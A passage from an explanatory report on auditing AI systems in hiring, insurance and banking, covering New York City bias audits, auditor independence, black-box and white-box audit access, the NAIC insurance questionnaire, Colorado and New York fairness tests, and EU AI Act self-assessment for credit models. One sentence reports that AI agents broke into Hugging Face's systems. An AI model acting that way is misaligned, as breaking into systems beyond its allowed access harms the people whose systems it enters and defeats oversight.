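The prescribed measure can also miss a gap between groups. For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank, and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the bank interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and five women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.33.

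Missing data cause a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some candidates was unknown, and the auditors left these people out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men (50 per cent) and 135 of 300 women (45 per cent), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 300 candidates did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 135 out of 600, or 22.5 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.45. If all were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.45.

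Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits that gave the number of unknown candidates. In 70 per cent of cases the lower bound was under 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. They acknowledge that this bound rests on an extreme assumption, that the missing candidates all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing candidates had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the share of cases under 0.8 fell to 28 per cent. An auditor who reported the bounds beside the ratio would give readers a much better idea of how reliable the ratio is.

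### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (5 per cent) had posted a report.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool is outside the scope, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has chosen not to publish, send its notices by email, or have put the documents where job seekers can't find them. Only some of these would be violations, and an outsider can't tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

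Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool. If two banks buy the same software to score candidates, the law applies to a bank that gives the score more weight than any other criterion, but not to one that gives the score and the interview equal weight. Each bank decides for itself whether the law applies, and candidates can't see how it weighs the score. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

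Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private, because the ratios could help someone sue them. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths test. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Published audits therefore probably show better results than audits as a whole.

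In Gerchick and colleagues' larger sample, 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier sample, where one ratio in 43 was that low, because each audit contains many ratios. At that rate, if each audit had 30 ratios, about half of audits would contain at least one low ratio by chance. Neither figure shows how the unpublished audits turned out.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of those about hiring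 tools never reached the department.

All 32 companies had published bias audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from a consultancy that sells such audits. The review is therefore weak evidence about employers that had published no audit. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review published audits better, but declined to set up a process for finding possible violations without waiting for complaints.

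The department may have changed its approach since then. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. Inspectors with the power to demand documents could find out whether an employer without a published audit uses a covered tool, which the students could not determine.

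### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In all four products, the organisation under audit, or its board, normally chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on whether this arrangement affects the results comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire a certified auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

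Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements.
- Independent engineers remeasured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
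- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system. There, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result does not depend on the new system attracting more honest firms.

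The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to receive accurate readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study.

The old system already had several common safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Misreporting was still widespread while factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. Accreditation and rotation alone may therefore not be enough to make AI audits reliable.

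The researchers introduced the main changes together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. It also covered only local audit firms earning small fees in one industry. A large accounting firm has more to lose from a scandal, and a bank's audit committee is more independent of the business than a factory owner is. These differences may reduce the pressure on the auditor without removing it, since the client can still hire another auditor next year.

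To adapt the method to credit models, a regulator could assign testers at random, pay them from a levy on lenders, and have a second team repeat one test in five on the same model version and data. This would probably work better for an approval ratio than for a judgement about governance, on which two honest auditors may disagree. Some regulators already control part of the process. UK regulators, for example, sometimes appoint the reviewer themselves.

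*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on auditing companies that develop the most advanced AI models, recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and their auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

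### What auditors can find out at each level of access

Even an independent auditor can report only what the available evidence shows. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explain several limits of black-box access, where a tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs. The tester can't try every possible input, so may easily miss rare failures, and can't examine the parts of the system separately. A developer who knows the test cases can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

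They also warn that methods for explaining a model's decisions without access to its workings are often unreliable. This is a particular problem for the reasons US lenders give in refusal letters. A tester might raise an applicant's income on a trial application, get an approval instead of a refusal, and conclude that low income was the reason. But the model might have reacted to the ratio of debt to income, in which case repaying debt would have helped just as much. With access to the model's workings, the tester could check which factor the lender should have named.

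White-box access provides those workings but not the system's history. For that, an auditor needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data, details of how the firm uses the system and the results of its internal tests. An outside tester may have to negotiate for one such document, the minutes of the meeting that set the 8 per cent cut-off. But Vadlamani and colleagues point out that outsiders can also have an advantage, because researchers and users often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests.

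How much access an auditor needs depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. In another, it had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different input.

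For the fairness gap, more data and computing power helped more than access to the model's workings. The amount of data matters because small samples give imprecise estimates. If a lender approves about 60 per cent of applicants, a comparison of 50 people in each of two groups has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so an auditor could miss a large gap. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to 1 point. An auditor who wants to measure a disparity would therefore gain more from a complete record of decisions than from the source code.

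Access was decisive for detecting swapped responses, and the network's early layers helped most. The experiments on both tasks used small models that the researchers trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to a bank's system. But the difference is relevant to any audit in which the firm supplies the evidence. A lender's outside auditor could reduce the risk of manipulation by comparing the test results with the live system's decisions, using records that the audited team can't alter.

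Firms can also restrict an auditor in other ways. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

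Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of AI developers, so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust. The levels range from one where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to one where the auditor can rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two not yet feasible. They also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. A bias audit of the card model could, for instance, state that the tester saw only inputs and outputs, that the bank supplied the data, and that the result applies to version 4.1. The bank would then know it needed a new test when version 4.2 went live on 14 August.

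## US insurers: a standard request for AI evidence and Colorado's testing rule

US insurers answer mainly to the states, because Congress left the regulation of insurance to them in 1945. A car insurer that sells policies in 30 states has 30 regulators, and any of them can ask how its AI works. The regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model rules that each state can adopt, change or ignore. In 2026, twelve states tested a standard set of questions about insurers' AI. Colorado has its own law on insurers' use of AI and has drafted a rule that requires specific statistical tests for racial disparities.

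### The 2023 model bulletin

In December 2023 the NAIC (2023) adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. States that adopt the bulletin issue it to insurers as an explanation of existing law on unfair trade practices, claims and rates. An insurer's decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", whatever tools it uses.

Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for AI that makes or supports regulated decisions. It should cover governance, risk controls and internal audit, and senior managers accountable to the board should run it. Controls should be stricter where AI could do consumers more harm. US bank guidance on models, by contrast, counts only financial consequences. An insurer that follows the bulletin can't treat a claims model as low risk merely because its mistakes save the insurer money at claimants' expense.

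The programme also applies to AI that the insurer buys. "Where appropriate and available", the contract should let the insurer audit the supplier or receive reports from qualified auditors, and should require the supplier to cooperate with regulators. Examiners may ask what audits the insurer has carried out under the contract, so an unused audit right is weak evidence of oversight. They may also request the model inventory, records of where data came from, validation results and audit documents.

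Insurers can show that they comply with the law in other ways, and the NAIC says it does not intend to require particular documents. An internal auditor will therefore usually get firmer criteria from the insurer's own written programme than from the bulletin. Not every insurer has an internal auditor. The NAIC's model rule on financial audits requires an internal audit function only if an insurer collects at least $500 million a year in premiums or belongs to a group that collects at least $1 billion.

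By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Some have added to it, including Connecticut, whose version requires an annual certification, according to the law firm Day Pitney (2024). Connecticut has since proposed that insurers keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims and be able to halt its unauthorised actions, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026).

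### The four exhibits

The NAIC's questionnaire, formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, is now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, the working group renamed it to reduce confusion about its purpose, since it is not a certification, a rating or a new law. Regulators can use it when examining an insurer's finances or treatment of customers, or in a separate enquiry. Version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) released in August, has four exhibits.

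Suppose a car insurer buys software from a supplier to estimate repair costs from claimants' photos. The software pays claims of up to $5,000 without human review, and an adjuster checks its estimates for larger claims.

**Exhibit A** covers how much AI the insurer uses. For each area of the business, such as marketing, claims or reserves, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses and how many it has added recently. The insurer also reports how many models directly affect consumers and how many could materially affect its finances. The claims software is one system but might contain two models, one that recognises damage and one that prices the repair. The regulator also requests a model inventory that shows each model's inherent risk, meaning its risk before any controls.

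**Exhibit B** covers governance, and regulators can choose a narrative or a checklist. In the checklist, the insurer gives a document name and page number for each of 16 subjects, including consumer complaints and the oversight of suppliers. The narrative requires more detail: for systems that directly affect consumers, the insurer explains whether a human is in the loop, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The car insurer would have to explain how it finds wrong payments on claims that no adjuster has seen.

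**Exhibit C** has 15 questions about each high-risk model. They cover its version number, supplier, limitations, most recent test date and any action that regulators have taken over its use. The insurer also states whether the model automates a decision, suggests one to a human or only supplies information.

Insurers set their own criteria for high risk, so an internal auditor has good reason to test the ratings. The NAIC defines inherent risk as the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting. If claims software consistently underestimates repair costs, the insurer saves money and might rate the model as low risk. A regulator could catch this by checking whether the models in Exhibit A's consumer columns also appear in Exhibit C.

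**Exhibit D** lists 24 types of data, including aerial imagery, driving behaviour, education and voice analysis, with a last row for anything else the regulator specifies. For each type, the insurer explains how the model uses the data and whether it came from the insurer's own records or a named supplier. A regulator might notice that a pricing model and a fraud model use the same supplier's risk score, so one bad score could raise a customer's premium and delay her claim.

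Regulators may start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI. The exhibits do not include a request for an internal audit report on the answers, although examiners can request one separately.

### The 2026 pilot and insurers' objections

The pilot states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. They began sending requests in March. Most chose one to ten insurers and two chose more, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026). Some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent a separate questionnaire.

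Trade groups had opposed the tool before the pilot began, as Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. In July 2026 the American Council of Life Insurers, whose members hold 93 per cent of the industry's assets, sent the NAIC detailed objections. It got some of what it wanted:

| Life insurers' request | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Exclude generalised linear models and other transparent models | The NAIC kept them but counts generalised linear models separately |
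| Delete Exhibit D or limit it to high-risk systems | The NAIC kept it, removed one column and lets regulators adapt it to the type of insurance |
| Define "AI model" | The NAIC added a definition |
| Remove legal and compliance work from Exhibit A | The NAIC removed it |
| Count a system as "currently in use" if the insurer used it in the past 12 months | The NAIC did not add this definition |
| Let insurers give several states the same answers | Regulators may accept earlier answers that are still current |

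The dispute about generalised linear models most affects how much work insurers have to do, because these models are standard in insurance pricing. Such a model gives each factor a fixed effect. For example, it might multiply an $800 base premium by 1.5 for a driver under 25 and by 1.1 for a city address to get $1,320. The life insurers argued that these formulas are well understood and that regulators may already review them. They cited the European insurance regulator's conclusion that the risks come mainly from governance and business practices, not from the type of model.

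The NAIC replied in the new draft that these models can also discriminate unfairly and need effective governance. It has the better argument, because someone still has to check whether a multiplier that raises premiums for people without a degree is justified, even if anyone can read it. The European conclusion is also a reason to ask about governance, which Exhibit B covers. Separate counts are a reasonable compromise, because a regulator can see when an insurer uses only familiar models and ask it fewer questions.

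States tried to reduce duplication by coordinating their requests. The law firm Fenwick describes monthly calls for this purpose, and the pilot states ended up meeting almost weekly. But an insurer still has no guarantee that one state will accept the answers it gave another.

Insurers also worried that their answers would become public. At a March meeting, a representative of property and casualty insurers asked about confidentiality. Pennsylvania's commissioner replied that the state would use the tool in financial analysis, which preserves confidentiality. Iowa's commissioner gave a similar assurance for financial and market conduct examinations. Under Version 5.0, regulators are to keep answers confidential "consistent with the requesting state's relevant authority" and cite the statutes that apply, but this does not create uniform protection. An insurer that receives a questionnaire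 outside an examination should find out which statute protects its answers before sending them.

Version 5.0 was still a draft, which the working group planned to revise again in October before putting a final version to a vote at the NAIC's November meeting. Even then, regulators could choose whether to use it in their examinations, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025).

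### Colorado's law and its draft tests

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, or models that rely on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. External data include credit scores, shopping habits, education and court records. A use is unfair if it correlates with a protected characteristic and produces a disproportionately negative outcome that exceeds its reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs. The law therefore covers effects as well as intentions. The 2026 federal change to Regulation B does not affect the Colorado law, because Regulation B covers credit.

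The Colorado Division of Insurance applies the law through regulations, only some of which are final. Its governance regulation took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and in 2025 the Division extended it to private car insurance and health benefit plans. Its quantitative testing rule is a draft from September 2023 that covers only life insurers. The Division did not adopt this draft when extending the governance regulation.

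Under the final regulation, an insurer that uses external data must have a board-supervised framework for governing that data, an up-to-date inventory of its data sources and models, and a record of changes. It must also document how it tests for unfair discrimination, but it can choose the method. Each year it files a compliance report that names the people responsible for each requirement. An officer must sign an attestation that the insurer complies, and if the officer can't, the insurer must submit a plan to correct the problem. Insurers that use no external data file an attestation saying so. The regulation doesn't require an outside audit, so the officer depends on the insurer's own checks. State law keeps the filings confidential.

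The draft testing rule is much more specific. Life insurers would estimate applicants' race much as Upstart's monitor did, but would use first names as well as surnames and addresses. They would then compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants. The comparison could control for the type and amount of cover, age, sex and tobacco use. An insurer would have to do more testing if a gap was both statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points.

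Suppose that a life insurer gets these results, and that the control variables make no difference:

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Gap | Significant? | More testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,000 | 90% | – | – | – |
| Black | 1,000 | 84% | 6 points | Yes | Yes |
| Hispanic | 1,000 | 87% | 3 points | Yes | No |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 40 | 82.5% | 7.5 points | No | No |

The largest gap does not lead to more testing, because 40 applicants are too few to rule out chance. Small insurers could pass every year for this reason, although combining several years of applications would give a more reliable answer.

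The adverse impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84 / 0.90, or 0.93, so this insurer would pass both the four-fifths rule and the 0.90 threshold that Upstart's monitor used. Colorado's test is stricter here because most applicants get cover, but it would be more lenient if approvals were rare. For example, if an insurer approved 14 per cent of white applicants and 10 per cent of Black applicants, the gap would be only 4 points but the ratio would be 0.71.

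A second test compares premiums per $1,000 of cover, with a threshold of 5 per cent. If white customers pay $2.00 a year and otherwise similar Black customers pay $2.12, the difference is 6 per cent, or $30 a year on a $250,000 policy. If that difference is statistically significant, the insurer has to investigate further.

The first round of tests does not control for medical history, so a gap might reflect differences in health. In the next round, the insurer would control for traditional underwriting factors, such as medical history, and test whether the external data contribute to the gap. This order reduces the risk that an insurer dismisses a disparity before anyone has measured it. If the external data caused unfair discrimination, the insurer would have to correct it.

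### New York's tasks for internal auditors

New York's regulator, which investigated the Apple Card, set out its expectations for insurers' underwriting and pricing in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024. Bailey (2024) reported in *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers* that the proposed version already included governance and fairness testing. A circular letter explains how the regulator interprets existing law. This one covers AI systems as well as external data, so it applies even to an AI model that uses only the insurer's own records.

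The insurer first assesses whether its AI or external data disproportionately harm a protected group. If they do, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If it finds one, it must still search for a less discriminatory alternative that would meet its business needs. The letter suggests several measures, including adverse impact ratios and standardised mean differences, but sets no threshold for passing. The life insurer with the 3-point gap for Hispanic applicants could stop testing under Colorado's draft, but in New York it would have to decide whether the gap was disproportionate and record its reasons.

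Insurers should test a system before they use it, regularly afterwards and whenever they make a material change to it. They can't rely solely on a supplier's claim that its product does not discriminate.

The letter is also more specific about internal audit than the NAIC bulletin is. It says auditors should check that staff follow policy, that validations happen on time, that documentation is accurate and complete, and that data are reliable. These tasks closely resemble those in the 2011 guidance for US banks. Since federal regulators withdrew that guidance in April 2026, a New York life insurer's auditors have had a more detailed official task list than a national bank's.

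### Planning an audit around a standard form

A standard form is most useful to regulators if they can compare the answers. If ten similar car insurers report between five and twelve claims models and an eleventh reports none, the regulator knows where to ask more questions. But firms can give different answers about identical systems. Suppose two insurers each have three models whose failure could cost $2 million, $8 million and $20 million. One uses a materiality threshold of $5 million and reports two models, while the other uses $10 million and reports one. Version 5.0 lets the regulator either set the threshold, which would make the answers easier to compare, or have the insurer disclose its own.

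Internal auditors can therefore start by checking how the insurer counted its AI systems. In the claims example, they would ask whether staff counted the two models separately and whether other departments used the same rule. A careful insurer will probably find more AI than a careless one and look riskier on the form, so regulators shouldn't treat a high count as a fault.

The answers also need to stay current. Suppose the car insurer completes the form for Iowa in April and the supplier replaces the pricing model in June. If Virginia asks in September, the insurer can't resend its answers without checking them, because the version number and test date in Exhibit C may now be wrong. An auditor could keep a list of the changes that require a new answer, such as a new version, data source or use, and check the list before each submission.

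Each answer should be traceable to evidence that someone else can check. The document names and page numbers in Exhibit B help, but they refer only to the policy. For each important answer, the insurer could also record who supplied it, the date, the system query or test behind it, and the number of the working paper where an auditor checked it. For example, if the form gives 30 June as the last test date, the working paper should contain that test, the version tested and the result.

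Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC working group in August that when asked about governance, insurers most consistently answered that a human was in the loop. Most of these answers came in conversation, because AM Best has no official process for collecting data on AI governance, and he had not seen much documentation. He suggested looking for cases where a person had challenged or changed a result, and where monitoring had led the insurer to act.

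The car insurer's auditors could apply this to the larger claims, which adjusters review. If adjusters changed only three of the software's last 4,000 estimates, either the software is very accurate or the adjusters are approving whatever it produces. To find out which, the auditors could have an independent repairer price 50 of those claims. If the repairer finds that ten of the estimates were far too low, the insurer needs to correct its answer on human review as well as the payments.

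## EU banks: self-assessment under the AI Act and yearly audit of capital models

A bank in the European Union may have to satisfy two separate laws about the same AI model. If the model helps decide who gets a loan, the EU AI Act requires the bank to assess the model itself and keep evidence of the result. If the bank also uses the model to calculate how much capital it needs, banking law requires its internal auditors, or a similar independent unit, to review it at least once a year. Most EU banks need to work out which rules apply, since 92 per cent were already using AI in 2025, according to the European Banking Authority's note *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025).

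### High-risk systems and the new timetable

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places detailed duties on others, which it classes as high-risk. Two high-risk uses matter most to financial firms. One is assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and the other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt. The high-risk list does not include credit scoring of companies or pricing of car insurance.

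These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit models, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

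The delay came about because the technical standards, the arrangements for conformity assessment and the European Commission's guidelines were unfinished, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to when these would be available. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but a bank may have to begin its assessment before the standards exist.

A system already in service on 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank could therefore launch a credit model in November 2027 and run it without a conformity assessment until it changes the design significantly. Its auditors would then need to know which changes the bank counts as significant, and whether it decided this before or after the first change.

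### A bank that builds its own scoring model

Suppose a German bank trains a machine-learning model on data about its past borrowers and uses it to approve or refuse consumer loans of up to €20,000. Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Using a system in-house counts as putting it into service, so this bank is both provider and deployer.

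De Palma, Di Maria and colleagues (2025) agree in *Audit Program on Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven Credit Risk Models* that a bank in this position is primarily a provider. All five work at the Italian bank UniCredit and write from the perspective of internal audit, but the views are their own.

If the bank bought the model, the supplier is normally the provider and the bank has only the lighter duties of a deployer. But a deployer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, modifying it substantially or changing the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank might buy software that forecasts customers' spending so that its app can send them budgeting tips. If the lending team starts using the forecasts to refuse loans, the bank takes on the provider's duties, possibly without anyone in compliance noticing. An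 auditor can look for this by comparing the supplier's stated purpose with the systems that receive the output.

### Conformity assessment by internal control

Before using its model, the German bank has to carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act. For credit and insurance systems the procedure is "internal control", set out in Annex VI, and it involves no outside certifier. The provider has to:

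1. Verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. Examine the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. Verify that the way it designed and developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system in use, are consistent with the documentation.

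The third step most resembles an ordinary audit test. If the documentation states that developers removed postcodes from the training data, someone should check this against the data and the code. The bank then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark, and registers the system.

Under Article 43, a credit model goes through internal control whether or not the harmonised standards, the official technical standards for meeting the Act, are ready. De Palma and colleagues list the absence of these standards among the conditions that make outside assessment compulsory, but that condition applies only to biometric systems.

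EU legislators gave two main reasons for relying on self-assessment. Existing certifiers had experience with product safety but little with systems such as credit models, which pose different kinds of risk. Self-assessment is also faster, which matters for a model that changes several times a year. Supervisors can check a regulated bank's self-assessment afterwards.

Self-assessment leaves the bank to judge its own product. Annex VI does not require the assessor to be independent of the developers, and it sets no sample sizes or minimum tests. A data scientist could in principle build the model, write its documentation and then judge that documentation satisfactory. Outside certification would not necessarily solve this problem. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported false readings, and a certifier competing for banks' business would have a similar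 incentive to be lenient.

Self-assessment is easier to defend for a large bank than for a small online lender. The bank has validators, internal auditors and a supervisor that visits regularly, while the lender may have none of these and still follow the same procedure. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to credit and insurance systems, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

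A bank can also make the assessment independent of the model's developers, which Annex VI does not require. The developers could compile the documentation, the validators could carry out the assessment, and internal audit could then repeat part of it. If internal auditors did the assessment, they would later have to audit their own work. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might support the first step, but it would not show that this model meets the Act.

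The bank must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. Changes that it planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. For example, if the documentation states that the bank will retrain the model every quarter on the same variables and reject any version whose error rate exceeds a stated limit, the bank can release four versions a year under one assessment. Adding data on applicants' phone use would probably require a new assessment. Internal auditors could check each of the last four releases against the limits in the original documentation.

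### Evidence duties and existing banking rules

Some of the Act's duties overlap with what banks already do, and the Act has several special rules for financial institutions:

| Duty under the AI Act | What the German bank needs | How far banking rules help |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | A description of the model's purpose, design, data, tests and limits, available for ten years | The bank keeps it with its banking records, but the content must still meet the Act |
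| Logs | Automatic records of the system's operation, kept for at least six months | The bank keeps them with its banking records |
| Quality management | Written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, suppliers and accountability | Compliance with banking governance rules mostly counts as compliance |
| Risk management | A continuing process to find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | The bank can combine it with existing risk procedures |
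| Monitoring after launch | A plan for collecting and analysing evidence about performance | The provider's plan can fit into existing monitoring; for the deployer's own monitoring, governance rules suffice |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | An assessment of the possible harm to applicants, before first use | No exemption, though a data protection assessment can cover part of it |
| Registration | An entry in the EU database | No exemption |

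The quality management rule gives banks the most leeway, but it has three exceptions. A bank must still show that it has the risk management system, post-launch monitoring and procedures for reporting serious incidents that the Act requires. An auditor who relied only on the bank's general governance policy would miss these.

In November 2025, the EBA published a comparison of the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, concentrating on AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines, but expected that banks would need to do some work to combine the two sets of rules. It planned to promote a common understanding among supervisors and cooperation between banking and AI authorities in 2026 and 2027. Legislators also showed little interest in a separate regime for AI in finance. In a follow-up document, the European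 Commission (2026) describes a European Parliament resolution on the subject as strongly endorsing its risk-based approach while asking for continued vigilance on consumer protection, financial stability and fundamental rights.

Banking rules and the AI Act do not contradict each other, so a bank can comply with both, but complying with one may not fully satisfy the other. Banking rules mainly protect the bank's solvency and its depositors. The AI Act also requires evidence about possible harm to people the bank turned away.

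The fundamental rights impact assessment is where this difference is clearest. Before first use, a bank that deploys a credit model has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the model
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the model is likely to affect
- what specific harm those people could suffer
- how humans will oversee the model
- what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

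For the German bank, one possible harm is that the model refuses recent immigrants because they have short credit histories. If the bank names that risk in its assessment and commits to reviewing such refusals manually, an auditor can test the commitment by taking 60 refusals of applicants with short histories and checking whether anyone reviewed them. The auditor couldn't test a vague statement that "human oversight is in place". The bank must send the assessment's results to the supervising authority, but it doesn't have to publish them.

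The provider's registration entry in the EU database is public and must include the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and a copy of the declaration of conformity. A refused applicant could learn that the bank has declared its model compliant, but would not see the test results behind the declaration.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a lender that may have to defend a loan refusal years later, though banks usually keep records longer.

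Banks may also lack the data they need to test for bias, because EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. The AI Act allows some processing of such data to detect and correct bias when other data won't do, under safeguards such as limited access and later deletion. The 2026 amendments widened this permission, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But a bank that has never collected applicants' ethnicity still has no ethnicity data to process. The US method estimates race from census tables by surname and area, which many EU countries don't have. The German bank can readily test approvals by age and often by sex. For ethnicity it might need a voluntary survey, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

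### What authorities can demand, up to source code

The Act normally gives enforcement at financial firms to the national financial supervisor. In Germany this is BaFin, which already checks whether firms avoid banned practices and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, according to banking.vision's *High risk AI in banking*. If the enforcing authority finds something relevant to the solvency of a bank in the euro area's joint supervision system, it must tell the European Central Bank (ECB).

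Under Article 74, the authority can have full access to the documentation and to the data that the provider used for training, validation and testing, where this is relevant and necessary for its task. It can also ask for remote access through a technical interface. To get the source code, it must make a reasoned request. It must also need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's high-risk requirements, and must have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

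Suppose self-employed people complain to BaFin that the German bank refuses almost all of them. BaFin reads the documentation, obtains the training data and compares it with recent applications. If it finds that a supplier has begun sending monthly instead of yearly incomes, that explains the refusals, and BaFin has no grounds to demand the code. It has much stronger grounds if identical applications get different scores and neither the documents nor further tests explain why.

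These conditions protect trade secrets and probably hinder the authority little in most discrimination cases, where records of decisions are more useful than code. The code matters more when an authority suspects that the bank tested one version and ran another. The bank could then dispute whether BaFin had exhausted the other methods, which could take months to resolve.

The authority must keep what it receives confidential. Refused applicants have a narrower right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A provider or deployer that breaches its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

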